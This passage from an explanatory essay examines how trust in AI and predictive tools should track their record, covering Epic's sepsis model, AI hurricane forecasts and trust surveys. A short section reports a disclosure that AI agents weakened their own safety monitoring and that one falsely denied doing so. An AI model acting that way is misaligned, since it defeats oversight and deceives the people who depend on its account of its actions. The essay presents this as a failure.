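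Patient Safety Solutions reports that the model detected 33% of the sepsis cases and raised no alert for 83% of the other patients. About 7% of the stays involved sepsis, so in 1,000 stays the model would catch 23 of 70 cases, miss 47 and raise about 158 false alarms. Doctors who responded to every alert would find sepsis about one time in eight.

University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic and the Michigan researchers had defined success differently. Unlike in many cases of distribution shift, the patients and cameras had not changed. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a clinical definition and excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened. The model also used antibiotics as an input. A doctor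 who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so a model can use the order to predict which patients will later be billed for sepsis without giving the doctor any new information.

Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a definition that mattered less to patients. In Jacovi and Miller's terms, hospitals were relying on a different contract from the one Epic had tested. Results also varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83 in independent tests of the first version.

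Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, uses a clinical definition of sepsis, and lets each hospital adjust the model to its own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems, all of which had made this adjustment. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, this time similar to or better than Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. The first version scored between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same visits.

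Even so, the scores and alerts mean different things in different places:

| Health system | AUC | Visits with sepsis | Score that catches 60% of cases | Alerts that are right at that score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 4.1% | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 6.4% | 29 | 26% |
| Emory (Georgia) | 0.90 | 3.5% | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth (Ohio) | 0.92 | 1.8% | 35 | 20% |

The scores run from 0 to 100. A score of 20 would set off an alert in Michigan but not in the other three systems, so a doctor who moved from Michigan to Georgia would have to relearn what a 20 means. The model has its highest AUC at MetroHealth, but its alerts there are right less often than in Oregon because fewer patients have sepsis. A doctor who judged the model by how often its alerts are right might therefore trust it less at MetroHealth, even though it is better there at distinguishing patients with sepsis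 from those without it.

The model also can't give a reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count. In Michigan, this excluded 30% of the patients who turned out to have sepsis. Alerts from the second version were already reaching doctors during the study, so they may have prompted the tests and antibiotics that later counted as signs of sepsis. This would make the model look more accurate than it is. Wong and colleagues found no jump in the rate of sepsis after the switch, which suggests this effect was small.

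In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 health-care organisations were still using the first version. Some may have kept it because it did well enough when they tested it on their own patients, or because replacing software takes work. But Wong and colleagues note that hospitals commonly introduce such tools without testing them locally. These studies show that an organisation can keep relying on a model after evidence against it appears, whatever its doctors think. None of them measured how much doctors trusted the model.

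### Hurricane forecasts

Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center (NHC) learn how good a model is much faster than hospital doctors do. They issue a new forecast every six hours while a storm is active and can compare each one with the storm's real path a few days later. A ten-day storm gives them about 20 five-day forecasts to check.

The NHC began using AI models in late June 2025, according to its operations chief, Dan Brown, in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), an AFP report published by eNCA. In 2026, it added Google DeepMind's model to some of its consensus aids, which blend the forecasts of several models. Older models mostly solve equations for the physics of the atmosphere or use simpler statistics from past storms. DeepMind's model is a neural network that learned patterns from large amounts of past weather data. Google DeepMind (2026)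 reports that the model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts.

Independent figures support the developer's claim. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the NHC, compared forecasts with real storms up to 6 September 2026. WPLG Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), by the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry, reports that DeepMind's model predicted storms' paths better than any other publicly available model, and that its five-day forecasts were up to 30% more accurate than the NHC's official ones. The model also beat the official forecasts at most time ranges in 2025. The 2026 season was unusual because a strong El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific, brought a record number of hurricanes there. The model's continued success is some evidence that it can cope with changed conditions, though two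 seasons are a short record.

In October 2026, conventional models at first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head towards south-eastern Louisiana. Meszaros (2026), in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, reported for NPR that DeepMind's model correctly predicted from the start that the storm would hit the western Florida Panhandle. But the National Hurricane Center's blended forecast predicted its strength better. Another AI model, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, has an even more uneven record. In 2025 it was very good at predicting storms' paths but so bad at predicting their strength that long-term averages would have done better. Forecasters can sensibly trust it to predict a storm's path but not its strength.

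Trust in these models is extrinsic, based on their record, but forecasters say they would also like to know how the models reach their answers. "We don't know why they might get a forecast right," Lowry told Meszaros, adding that the same was true of wrong forecasts. Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, said that not knowing "makes us a little uncomfortable". Both still recognised that DeepMind's model was good, and Lowry called it by far the best that forecasters had ever seen.

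The NHC also has a way to adjust its reliance on models without explanations. One of its consensus aids, HCCA, draws on the models that have performed best and corrects their usual errors as the season goes on. A simple version of this idea gives each model a weight that depends on its average error $e_i$:

$$w_i = \frac{1/e_i^2}{\sum_j 1/e_j^2}$$

If one model is typically off by 100 miles and another by 150, the first gets 69% of the weight. If an update doubled the first model's error to 200 miles, its weight would fall to 36% after enough new storms to measure the change. HCCA's actual method is more elaborate, but it also relies less on a model that gets worse, even if nobody knows why it did. A hospital could do something similar only if it regularly learned the true diagnoses.

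The NHC knowingly gives up some accuracy to keep its forecasts steady, because a model's predicted path can swing back and forth every few hours and officials can't keep ordering and cancelling evacuations. When Hurricane Lowell passed Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had the smallest errors overall, but its forecasts jumped around, and Franklin thought the official forecast had settled on the right path sooner. Judged only by the size of their errors, the NHC's forecasters would seem to rely on DeepMind's model too little. Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments, where people working with an AI that was better than them at the task tended to do worse than the AI alone.

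Brown also pointed out that specialists examine live data from aircraft and satellites on the storm's current structure, which an algorithm's predicted path doesn't take into account. He has an interest in the value of his staff's work. Testing that value would require comparing official forecasts with an automatic blend of the same models, on steadiness and usefulness as well as error.

The speed of AI development limits what any track record can show. Lowry says developers can update AI models within months or even weeks, whereas conventional models get an update once a year at most. A forecaster who trusts DeepMind's model because of its 2025 results may be using a different version in 2026. Testing the new version on past storms helps if those storms were not in its training data, but only new storms can show how well it performs in a season unlike earlier ones.

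### Failures that a record of results can miss

Forecasters can compare a predicted path with the real one, but some failures don't appear in a system's results. ABC News reported in October 2026 (*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*) that OpenAI had disclosed cases in which its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, weakened the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so.

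An agent that behaves like this is not working as intended, even if it completes its task perfectly. The false denial also means that users can't rely on the agent's own account of what it did. They need records of its actions that it cannot change.

### Surveys of use and trust

Opinion surveys cover far more people than these cases do, but their questions are much vaguer. The University of Melbourne and KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025). About two thirds said they used AI regularly, but only 46% were willing to trust it. In the countries also surveyed in 2022, trust had fallen as use increased. Yet about two thirds of employees who used AI at work had relied on its output without evaluating it. People who say they don't trust AI may therefore still accept its answers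 unchecked. Experiments have also found gaps between stated trust and reliance.

Software developers have also come to trust AI less as they use it more. More than 49,000 answered the 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a website where programmers ask and answer questions, according to Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025). The share using or planning to use AI tools rose from 76% in 2024 to 84% in 2025, while the share who trusted the tools' accuracy fell from 43% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* (2025). Active distrust rose from 31% to 46%, according to The Letter Two's *Developer Confidence in AI Is Dropping, Even as Use Rises* (2025). Distrust grew partly because fewer developers were undecided, with the share who neither trusted nor distrusted the tools falling from 26% to 21%.

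Trust fell over that year even though coding models improved. Developers may have been poorly calibrated, but they may also have started with unrealistic expectations, or given the tools harder tasks as they got better. Many complained of code that was almost right, and most spent more time fixing it than they had expected. Waters (2026), in *Stack Overflow Survey*, says they usually use AI for drafts and check the work themselves. Developers can get a lot out of a tool they don't trust because they can run the code to see whether it works.

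Waters also notes that Stack Overflow recruited respondents mainly through its own channels. Developers who trust AI most may now ask a chatbot instead of visiting the site. If many of them left between the two surveys, average trust among respondents would have fallen even if nobody had changed their mind.

Polls of the general public avoid that problem. In March, Quinnipiac University (2026) asked American adults how often they thought they could trust "the information generated by AI". Of the 1,397 people polled (a figure from HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds*), 3% said almost all of the time, 18% most of the time, 49% only some of the time and 27% hardly ever. These percentages had barely changed since April 2025. Over the same period, the share who had never used AI tools fell from 33% to 27%, and the share who used them for research rose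 from 37% to more than half.

The wording of the question has a large effect on such figures. A month earlier, YouGov (2026) asked Americans how much they trusted AI, whereas Quinnipiac asked how much of the time they thought they could trust it. About 35% in YouGov's poll trusted AI at least a fair amount, while 21% in Quinnipiac's thought they could trust it at least most of the time. This difference is much larger than the change in trust that Quinnipiac found over a year, so comparing results from different polls can easily suggest a trend that doesn't exist.

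None of these surveys can show whether people trust AI too much or too little, because AI systems differ in capability and there is no single level to compare people's trust with. Suppose someone uses a translation tool that is right 95% of the time and a legal chatbot that is right 40% of the time. She might reasonably answer that she trusts AI "only some of the time" and know exactly when to rely on each tool. Another person might give the same answer because of a news story, then follow the legal chatbot's advice without checking it.

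Surveys could come closer to measuring trustability by asking about one product that respondents use. Before and after a change of camera, a hospital could ask its dermatologists how many of their classifier's next 100 "melanoma" results they expect to be right. It could then compare their answers with the laboratory's findings.
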